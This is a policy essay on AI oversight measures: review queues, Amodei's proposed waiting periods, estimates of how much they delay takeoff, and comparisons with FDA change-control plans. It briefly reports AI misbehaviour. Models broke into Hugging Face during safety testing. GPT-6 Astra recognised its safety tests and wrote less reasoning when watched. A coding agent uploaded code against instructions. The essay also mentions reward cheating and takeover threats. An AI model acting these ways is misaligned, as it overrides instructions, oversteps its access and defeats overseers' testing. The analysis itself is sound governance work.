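Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide with real users than in a simulated task, because people notice when a model stops being useful. That is a fair argument for fast updates when the people affected would complain, but someone who gets help with a weapon from a badly adjusted model won't complain.

The benefits of faster updates can also be modest. In a comparison test with users of Composer 1.5, the new method made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to survive in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Most programmers could wait four weeks for gains of this size, though a fix for a serious security fault would be more urgent.

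### What surveys of software teams found

Companies have long used approval boards to control changes to ordinary software. The *2014 State of DevOps Report*, a survey by Puppet Labs, found that teams needing external approval released software much more slowly. The approvals had no effect on how quickly teams recovered from failures and only a negligible effect on how many changes failed. Teams whose members reviewed one another's work did better.

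For *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people and asked about formal processes that required a board or a senior manager to approve significant changes. Respondents at organisations with such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. Teams in that group released changes between once a month and once every six months, and 46–60% of their changes caused a problem that needed fixing. The best teams released several times a day, with a failure rate of 0–15%.

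DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its data did support the hypothesis that extra approvals slow a team down, so it releases larger, riskier batches less often. DORA's guidance page *Streamlining change approval* describes a vicious cycle in which a company responds to failures by adding approvals, which make its batches larger and more likely to fail.

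The surveys can't establish that approval boards cause poor performance, because DORA questioned people at one point in time and relied on their own accounts of their teams. It recruited respondents through its contacts, sponsors and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably leaned towards teams already familiar with DORA's preferred methods. The link between approvals and performance also passed a looser statistical test than most other links in DORA's model.

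Cause and effect could also run the other way. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so the worst-performing teams may have approval boards because they were already failing.

Some later accounts claim more than this evidence supports. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a book by DORA researchers as calling external approval worse than no approval process at all. The book found that external approval was associated with slower recovery from failures, whereas Puppet Labs had found no effect on recovery. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* found that companies with less rigid and less manual approval managed changes more effectively, but both publishers sell tools that automate such work.

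Another difficulty in applying these results to AI is that "external" in the surveys meant outside the team, and the approver was often a manager in the same company. DORA suggests that boards catch few errors because their members are too far from the change to understand its effects, whereas SecureBio's biologists spent their review testing the model themselves. The surveys also counted common failures such as outages, so a process that prevented one rare disaster might not change the figures. The finding that approval slows teams down probably applies to AI, since a queue causes delay whoever does the review, but the finding that approval doesn't prevent failures is much weaker evidence about AI reviews.

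### How AI developers might respond to a queue

None of the main outside reviewers can block a release, so nobody has yet seen how AI developers would behave under a binding queue. The software surveys and the companies' current practices give some indication.

DORA's results document larger batches in ordinary software. It is a safe inference that AI developers would also combine changes, because each submission would take weeks. Suppose each change has a 5% chance of containing a fault serious enough for rejection. A bundle of ten then has about a 40% chance of being rejected, and nine good changes may wait while the developer finds the faulty one. One advantage of bundling is that reviewers test the changes together and can catch a dangerous combination, such as a looser classifier and a more capable model.

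**Changing parts that don't need review.** If reviewers had to approve only changes to the weights, a developer could still add tools, rewrite the system prompt or let the model use more computing power on each answer. This too is an inference, but developers in a hurry already change whichever part of the system is quickest to change, as OpenAI did when it first corrected GPT-4o's flattery through the system prompt.

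**Using models internally for longer.** ChinaTalk, a newsletter about technology and China, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models inside the company for months. They do this without a binding review queue, so it isn't evidence of evasion. Requiring review only before public release would give them another reason to do it. Kwon and Casper argue that companies gain too much from internal use to give it up, and that it produces none of the user reports, press coverage or independent research that follow a public release. Longer internal use would therefore leave outsiders knowing less about the newest models.

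A review queue delays safety fixes as well as new features unless its designers exempt them. If OpenAI had needed a four-week review before correcting or withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, that version would have stayed in use for another month. Restoring a version that reviewers have already approved shouldn't need a second approval, but a fix that uses a newly trained classifier is harder to exempt because the classifier could have faults too.

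Reviewers could move safety fixes to the front of the queue. In the busy queue with 1.8 submissions a month, suppose one submission in ten is a safety fix and reviewers start on it as soon as they finish their current review. The average time for a fix falls from five months to one, while the average for everything else rises only to 5.4 months. A month is still a long time to leave a dangerous fault in place, and developers would have a strong motive to describe features as safety fixes. DORA recommends making the ordinary process fast enough to handle emergencies, which would remove that motive.

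### What the extra time can buy

The main argument for accepting some delay is that reviewers need time to find faults. If they found 30% of the remaining serious faults each week, they would have found 30% after one week, 76% after four and 94% after eight. They would find far more in the first month than in the second, and whether the second month is worth the delay depends on how much harm the remaining faults could do. Nobody has measured such a rate for AI models, but SecureBio's curtailed review of GPT-6 Astra shows that a short deadline can leave tests undone.

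This argument supports longer reviews, but it doesn't justify making submissions wait in a queue. In the five-month example, the average submission waits four and a half months and is under review for only two weeks. An understaffed review process could therefore delay models far longer than the EU Code's 20 business days while giving reviewers less time to examine each one.

A model can also cause harm while it waits for review. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios cites the breach as a sign that some of the most dangerous behaviour can appear before release. For every extra month a model spends in the queue, the company must keep it secure and contain whatever it does in tests.

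### Whether competitors catch up during a delay

Companies also worry that rivals will overtake them during a review. The predictability of the wait may affect this more than its length. A fixed four-week delay would not change the order of releases among companies under the same rules. An unpredictable queue could, because one company might wait three months while another that submitted a few days later gets its result in two weeks.

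Foreign rivals would not be under the same rules. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. If American companies held each new model back for seven months, this lead could disappear.

ChinaTalk argues that holding back American models probably wouldn't help Chinese developers catch up, because they learn from those models. They can distil the models by training on their answers, copy techniques that others have shown to work, and buy training datasets months later at a much lower price. Holding a model back deprives them of some of this.

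The article's main estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

If American companies delayed every release by one month but continued development at the same speed, followers would learn from models a month older. They would fall at most a month further behind those companies' best internal models. The gap between the products each side sold would stay about the same, because the American products would also be a month older.

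On these figures, the protection would run out at a delay of about six and a half months. Followers would by then have lost everything they gained from distillation and would continue on their own, 13 months behind. Any longer delay would let them catch up in public products, and a 13-month delay would erase the American lead in those products. A four-week review is far below that limit, though delays from a badly overloaded queue might come close to it.

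There is some evidence that Chinese developers depend on American models. The Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. One of The Business Times' anonymous sources attributed this partly to better American safeguards against distillation. New restrictions on computing power were threatening to delay the model further. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3.

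Better safeguards against distillation would also weaken the case for delaying releases. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, followers will learn much less from released models, so delaying a release will do less to hold them back.

Followers don't always need access to the model, either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread through gossip, job moves and public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies released their own. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to help others do it, so even a public notice that a model had entered review could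 help competitors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the warning and reports that nobody its author, Qian, asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough. Amodei was writing about the pace of development. Review before public release leaves that pace mostly unchanged, since the company can use the model internally during the review. Review before internal use would slow the leader's research, but it would slow followers only to the extent that they depended on that research.

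## Waiting periods before a new model may help build its successor

A waiting period bars a developer from using a new model to build more capable ones until a fixed time after training. It is meant to slow the developer's research, whereas a review before internal use does so as a side effect. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days and proposed that the law require every frontier developer to wait longer.

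Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and the rods absorb enough neutrons to stop the reaction from running away. Similarly, each AI model can speed up work on the next. Amodei wants the wait to keep that loop slow enough for people to study a model before it helps build another.

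### What the rule forbids

Anthropic's rule is to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable. It may use the model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, according to Tech Trenches, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

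For the legal version, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. The wait would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

Both versions need to define how large an advance triggers the wait. Otherwise a developer could split a big improvement into steps too small to count. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. Once a checkpoint is substantially more capable than that model, the rule covers the whole model family. Models below a set level of ability are exempt, and a developer that wrongly claims an exemption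 faces a penalty.

### Where safety work ends

The safety exemption lets Anthropic's safety teams study a new model straight away, which is a good use of the two weeks. But it makes the rule depend on a distinction between safety work and other work that is often unclear.

When a new model does safety work, it can also make its successor more capable. Suppose version 5 finishes training on 1 April and the developer puts it to work on safety. One team asks it why models sometimes cheat on programming tasks, and it finds and repairs a fault in the scoring procedure. Version 6 will cheat less and program better, because training now rewards code that works. Another team asks version 5 to look for security flaws in the training software. While fixing one, it rewrites a slow component, which makes every later training run cheaper and version 6 more capable.

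Anthropic itself decides which side of the line such work falls on. A Tech Trenches writer who uses AI coding agents every day compares the 14-day rule to the file of written instructions that those agents are supposed to follow. One agent twice uploaded code despite an instruction in capital letters to leave it alone.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to avoid drawing the distinction under a different rule, which would require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety. Auditors would check that the company published all the code and results from that share, with limited exceptions, rather than judge what counts as safety. A company would have little reason to pass off valuable capabilities research as safety work if its competitors could read it. The same condition could apply to exempt work during a waiting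 period, although some security work would have to stay secret.

annawang's proposal draws the line elsewhere. It bars all internal use of a new checkpoint except safety testing, so the model couldn't repair the scoring procedure or the training software until the wait was over. That is much easier to check, but safety researchers lose the help of the newest model for the whole period.

### What reviewers could do during the wait

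A waiting period gives people time to study the model but doesn't ensure that anyone does. Amodei's essay proposes other legal requirements that would have people study it during the wait. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment whenever they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check that each company's safety practices worked as described.

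A 14-day wait includes ten business days, which is more than UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6 or SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra, but only half of the 20 in the EU Code. A 60-day wait includes about 43 business days, enough for a full review, some repairs and a second full review.

annawang describes how the testing might proceed. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and sends an auditor a hash of each one, a short code calculated from the exact weights. The wait for that checkpoint starts when the auditor receives the hash. It lasts ten days at first and could rise to 90, because some problems take a long time to appear, such as those that arise among large groups of agents or in models that remember earlier work. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and a standards body or the legislature then confirms or revokes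 the decision.

The developer may continue training during the wait. annawang considered forbidding this but decided that a ban would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints. A ban would also let better training methods accumulate unused, so progress would jump when training resumed.

If the developer files a checkpoint every week and the wait is 60 days, eight or nine checkpoints are waiting at any time, and the newest one available to staff is always about two months old. Reviewers could not examine that many thoroughly at once, so they would probably pick the ones that differed most from what they had already seen.

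### The separate delay to pretraining

Many headlines about the essay focused on another decision, to delay pretraining Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

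This hold happens once, before a model exists, while the 14-day rule applies to each new frontier model after training. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland expects the pretraining delay to have much less effect than that suggests. In his group's model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, then use the better methods in the training run. The case for the delay must therefore rest mainly on the security and alignment work done in those weeks.

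### How much time a wait buys

The best-known estimate of how long these waiting periods would delay superintelligence comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). ASI (artificial superintelligence) is AI far more capable than the best human experts. The paper adds waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI progress might accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

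Lifland used his group's modelling to estimate the delay to two earlier milestones. The results are medians of very wide distributions. Both sets of figures come from the same group, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5–5 months |
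| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each new version requires 12 units of research. Staff complete two units a month with version 4, three with version 5, four with version 6 and six with version 7. Version 5 has just finished training, and the developer must wait two months before using each new version.

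| Version under development | Months without a wait | Months with a two-month wait | Months if all research stopped during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 6 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Version 7 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Version 8 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Total | 9.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 |

For version 6, staff spend two months working with version 4 and complete four units. They then need 2.7 months with version 5 to finish the other eight. The three waits add up to six months but delay version 8 by only 1.8. As long as the wait is shorter than the time needed to build the next version, each one costs:

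delay = length of wait × (1 − old pace ÷ new pace)

Waiting to use a new model delays research very little if the model would barely speed it up, but a two-month wait sets research back by 1.6 months if the model would make it five times faster.

The total delay can still exceed the length of a single wait, because each improvement has its own waiting period. If a developer makes many small improvements and the waits are short, the total delay is roughly the length of one wait multiplied by the natural logarithm of the overall increase in the pace of research. If research became ten times faster by the end, a 60-day wait would add about 138 days and a 14-day wait about 32. Those figures are close to Gould and Bostock's, though tenfold is an arbitrary choice and the takeoff model is much more detailed. In Lifland's estimates, later milestones have longer delays because research has accelerated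 more by the time AI reaches them.

### Which assumptions matter most

Any takeoff model has to assume how much improvements in AI speed up research. In the formula, this assumption determines the gap between the old and new paces. If progress came in a few large jumps, the previous model would be far behind the new one, and each wait would delay research by nearly its full length. If a shortage of computing power for experiments held research back, a better model would speed it up less, so a wait would cause less delay.

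Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the arguments of researchers who doubt that there will be a runaway loop. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and that each further gain in ability speeds up research by less. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive. If they are right, a waiting period would delay progress very little, but there would also be little acceleration to control.

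Lifland also assumed that the wait took effect in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. A law that covered only major new models would let a company use smaller improvements immediately. The pace would then rise between waits, and the total delay would be shorter. Work done under the safety exemption would shorten it further if it made future models more capable.

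A waiting period also causes less total delay if it is introduced after AI has already made research several times faster, because it will not have slowed that earlier acceleration.

### What METR's estimate implies for 14 days

METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of how much a waiting period could slow progress now. According to Noahpinion, METR used Anthropic's internal index of model ability, rather than Epoch AI's public one, to estimate that ability was improving at 1.9 times its former pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration of late 2025, but its attribution of roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI was a guess.

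If both central figures are right, the pace would have risen from 1 to only about 1.2 without the AI contribution. Anthropic would therefore lose about five days if it had to go back to its older AI tools for 14 days, because it would work at a pace of 1.2 instead of 1.9. Across METR's range, the loss would be between 2.6 and 7.5 days. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the rule makes the company go back only one model.

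This is why a 14-day wait seems like a small burden today. The 37 days in Gould and Bostock's result come from many such waits during a period when AI speeds up research much more than it does now. Anthropic's early experience with the rule will show whether the company can follow it, but little about how well the rule would work during a rapid takeoff.

### Whether four months would be enough

In his first pacing essay, published in September, Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the passage. Gould and Bostock use that delay as their benchmark, and 126 days is about a third of one year.

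A 60-day wait causes a delay 2.1 times as long. If that ratio held for longer waits, a wait of about 174 days would cause a one-year delay. But the ratio is 2.6 for a 14-day wait and falls as the wait gets longer, so a one-year delay would probably require a wait of more than 174 days. One likely reason the ratio falls is that a long wait slows improvement overall, so the older model doesn't get as far behind.

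Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer. He doesn't think an extra year would be enough, because he expects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

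Part of this disagreement is about how close the danger is. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take control within six to 12 months and wants a pause. thezvi thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. If Christiano is right, there would be too little time for the delay from a 60-day wait to build up, since most of it comes from repeating the wait over a long series of improvements.

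Defenders of the proposal can reply that 60 to 90 days is only a starting point. An agency could extend the wait when it saw research speeding up, and companies would already have the procedures in place. Lifland gives Anthropic's 14-day version some credit as practice in a method the industry may need later.

### Whether outsiders could check it

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company is following the rule. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a broader argument from the history of arms control. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests, because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. The SALT agreements, which Amodei takes as his model for an international speed limit, capped missiles that satellites could count. A data centre where a model is training its successor looks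 the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

That is a serious difficulty for an agreement with a country that won't admit inspectors, but less serious for a domestic law that requires companies to admit embedded evaluators. The evaluators could check when training ended and which version of the model answered each internal request in the following weeks, without needing to measure the rate of self-improvement.

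Version records show which model staff used but not what they used it for. To enforce Anthropic's rule, evaluators would also have to sort permitted safety work from forbidden capabilities work. With about 30,000 agents running on Anthropic's main platform, evaluators could read only a sample of the work. Under annawang's stricter rule, any request from outside the testing team would be a violation, and evaluators could find it with a simple search of the records.

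### The power to extend or block

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, considers the regulator the weak point of Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about making officials trustworthy, even though the plan would let them shut down AI projects. He also expects the large developers to write the rules and use them to keep out newcomers.

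A fixed wait gives officials less power than most kinds of regulation. If the law requires 60 days for every covered model, an official can't shorten the wait for a friendly company or lengthen it for a critic. Complying would also cost a small company much less than writing long risk reports. Le Pogam's objection applies more strongly to two other parts of the plan, which let the agency extend the wait at its discretion and let the government block training, internal deployment or release.

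Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he still prefers the government's judgement to the companies' own. Congress could limit the agency's discretion by capping how long it can extend the wait and requiring it to publish its reasons. These limits would make the power harder to abuse, but the cap might also prevent officials from extending the wait long enough in a real emergency.

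In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress set out criteria for policies that make sense while the risk is still uncertain. Such policies should do little harm if the danger turns out to be small, should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and should not create a regulator that is likely to be misused. A fixed legal wait does well on the first criterion, because it delays research only to the extent that new models speed it up. The power to extend the wait makes the last criterion harder to meet.

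### Losing ground to rivals

Anthropic's rule applies only to Anthropic. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Logan Kilpatrick of Google had spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" there. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that a company that wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first, because each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

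A wait of a few days is unlikely to change how the leading companies rank, which is probably one reason Anthropic could adopt the short version alone. A 60-day wait is a better candidate for legislation, because a law would apply to all American companies. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, so they might not be able to agree on a 60-day wait privately.

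Chinese developers would not have to follow an American law. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers restrictions on how American companies develop their models, including limits on using AI to automate AI research. It concludes that these restrictions would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it.

The estimates above fit that conclusion. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60-day wait set them back about four months and Chinese developers didn't slow down, the remaining lead would be two to eight months. Lifland and colleagues expect Chinese developers to slow down somewhat, because they depend partly on American models and methods. But when progress is accelerating, a two-month lead or a four-month loss could mean a much larger difference in ability than it does today.

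Qian doubts that policymakers will ever think the lead is large enough to give some of it up. Without an agreed figure for how large is enough, the argument about China counts equally against a 14-day wait and a nine-month one, even though their effects would be very different.

### Alternatives to a 60-day wait

In August 2026, almost four months before Amodei's proposal, Lifland and colleagues described four ways for the US government to slow frontier AI development. They suggest starting with the simplest and moving towards more demanding ones, but choosing only one of the middle two.

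| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | Companies spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers | Useful mainly as a stopgap |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety work with published results | Companies may still progress quickly with the rest |
| Limit on the models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must know which models researchers use |
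| Maximum level of risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month, as judged by outside assessors | Nobody can yet measure this reliably |

The third option is like Amodei's wait but much longer, with nine months between training and use. A developer would often have to work with a model several versions old. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. If it had finished training on its release date, Anthropic's researchers could have started using it in late August 2026, a month after the company released Opus 5. Another reason for such a long gap, according to Lifland and colleagues, is that it delays when researchers start relying on models capable of sabotaging their work or secretly shaping the next model's goals.

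Limits on computing power avoid the need to determine which model helped with which task. Under the example figures, a company could use at most 5% of its computing power for research it didn't publish. Auditors would check how the company divided its computing power. The government would measure the resulting models and adjust the shares if progress was still too fast. In December, Lifland said he preferred limits on computing for AI research to blocking models at particular capability thresholds.

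The risk limit comes closest to what the rules are supposed to achieve, since a developer with a convincing safety case could move faster. Lifland and colleagues consider a well-run version ideal but acknowledge that it is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government, because so much depends on judgement. The example limit of just under 1% a month would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year.

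### A fixed wait and a review that the model must pass

A waiting period ends on a set date, while a review that requires approval ends when the reviewers are satisfied. annawang treats these as alternative ways to set the length of a delay, but they guard against different failures.

If version 5 of a model finishes training on 1 April, a 14-day wait ends on 15 April. The developer can plan around that date, and a shortage of reviewers can't extend it. But the developer may then use version 5 to help build version 6, even if reviewers discovered on 14 April that it sabotages safety tests or haven't had time to examine it.

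GPT-6 Astra's testers had time to raise doubts before its release but no power to act on them. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A longer wait would have given them more time to investigate, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to release the model.

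A required approval could have kept version 5 away from the version 6 teams while the problem remained. But requiring approval doesn't alone guarantee a slower loop, because reviewers with good automated tests might approve a model in two days. Faster reviews would let each model start work on the next one sooner. A fast review could also miss the slow-developing problems that annawang describes.

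Requiring a review also does not guarantee that it will be demanding. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that a determined company could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without revealing much. Anthropic already maintains one safety framework for California's law and another as its own policy. A minimum wait would at least give embedded evaluators some time to find what such a report left out.

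Lawmakers could require both a 60-day wait and an approval. Reviewers would then be under no pressure to finish before day 60, and the developer couldn't proceed on day 61 with a serious fault unresolved. But if too few reviewers were available, developers would wait well beyond 60 days and lose the predictable date that makes a fixed wait attractive to them.

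## How medicine, nuclear power and banking sort changes for approval

A shortage of reviewers matters less if most changes don't need their approval. Regulators of medical devices, nuclear plants and banks have long relied on companies to sort their own changes under a legal test. Companies ask permission for the serious changes and keep records of the rest for inspectors to check. In 2025, China instead told carmakers to update their driver-assistance software less often.

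### Medical AI: approving changes in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most medical AI before it goes on sale. The maker generally has to apply again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) reports that the 168 devices authorised in 2024 waited a median of 162 days, with a range of 23 to 887. At the median wait, a maker that retrained its model every quarter would have a new version ready before the FDA had decided on the last one.

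Since December 2022, US law has offered a way round this. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes future changes and how the maker will test them, and the FDA reviews it together with the device. If the agency authorises both, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

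- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the performance it should achieve and how often the maker expects to make it. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test.
- The modification protocol gives the method, including where new data will come from, how retraining will work, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will hear about it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

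FDA's August 2025 version of the same guidance keeps this structure. The guidance isn't binding, but the duty to follow an authorised plan is.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor whose AI model reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must show a significant fall in false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it catches) must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

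Suppose the original device catches 90% of unstable patients and the margin is two points. A retrained version catches 89.5% in testing, with a statistical range of 88.4% to 90.6%. It passes because the bottom of the range is above the 88% minimum. With fewer test patients, the same 89.5% might have a range of 86% to 93%, and the maker couldn't release the update. Every update is compared with the original device rather than the previous version, which prevents small losses from adding up. If each update lost 1.5 points, the second would fail because it would be three points below the original.

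In the FDA's second scenario, the maker retrains the same monitor and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The plan permitted the retraining, but the maker has to apply again before advertising the new ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions and the FDA has never considered what doctors might do with them.

The other examples draw the line in similar places.

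| Device | Change | New application? |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Run on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | No |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use images from a heat-sensing camera | Yes, the plan doesn't mention it |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Offer it directly to patients | Yes, this brings risks that the plan doesn't address |
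| Ventilator-settings software | Retrain for a group of patients named in the plan, using the agreed tests | No |
| Ventilator-settings software | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard | Yes, the maker departed from the protocol |

The last row is the most useful for anyone designing a review gate. The FDA approved the maker's planned change together with the test for it, so a developer that switches to a more convenient test loses the approval.

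Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, was updated under a plan the FDA had authorised with the original product. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse than the original for particular groups of patients.

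### Who checks the device maker

The maker decides whether a change fits its plan and records its reasoning. If the maker is wrong, the FDA may find out when it inspects those records, or when the maker next files an application and has to summarise its changes. A device changed outside its plan generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under federal law, and the FDA can have it seized or seek a court order.

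A gradual loss of accuracy in medical AI can leave little for an inspector to find. Hospitals and manufacturers report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring adaptive medical AI, points out that such a decline isn't a reportable event. If a model that used to miss five tumours in a hundred now misses eight, no single missed tumour looks like a software fault.

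FDA rules already make some urgent fixes easier. A maker usually needs no new application to patch a security hole or to restore software to the specification the FDA last cleared. For the highest-risk devices, a maker can begin certain safety improvements while the agency is still considering them. A plan can also include criteria for returning to an earlier version. A newly trained model does not qualify for this treatment, even if it is safer, unless the plan covers it.

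### Few makers use the plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted how many AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. Only 43 of 794 did (5.4%), according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers called this a missed opportunity and said they couldn't identify what was holding makers back, since both experienced and inexperienced companies had obtained plans.

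Other counts are higher than the 43 devices with plans that Dabek and colleagues found across all specialties over three years. Almarie and colleagues found plans in 28 of the 168 devices from 2024 alone, and a preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025, for a total of 50. Inconsistent FDA records are a likely reason for the mismatch. The preprint found that the FDA's database conflicted with the agency's published summaries for nine of the 34 radiology devices with plans. All three studies found that most makers don't use these plans.

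The public can see only part of what the plans contain. Of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined, 90% publicly listed the modifications, 83% described the protocol and 72% mentioned an impact assessment. The radiology preprint scored public documents against eight items drawn from FDA guidance, with an average score of five. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring of device performance or said how much drift would prompt retraining. The confidential plans may be better, since these studies graded only what the FDA and the makers had published, but hospitals have only the public part when deciding whether to trust an update.

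Low use of the plans might mean that makers rarely retrain. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, traced 416 AI devices through FDA records up to mid-2023, before the plans were in general use. Makers had updated 101 of them at least once, with a median gap of 17 months, but reported retraining on new data for only six. Far more had gained a function, such as looking for fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. Retraining may have been more common, because makers reported unspecified changes to the model for another 22 devices, and changes too small to need an application don't appear in the records. Wu and colleagues think makers have a stronger commercial reason to add features they can advertise than to improve existing ones.

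### An update that helps one hospital and harms another

Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of retraining. They trained models to spot a collapsed lung on chest X-rays at three US hospitals, then fine-tuned each on 5,000 images from one of the others. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray showing the condition above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

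The model from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston scored 0.782 on images from the National Institutes of Health. Retraining it on images from that site raised its score there to 0.850 but lowered its score on the original Boston patients from 0.878 to 0.610, not far above guessing. Scores at the original site fell in all six pairings, by an average of 0.176.

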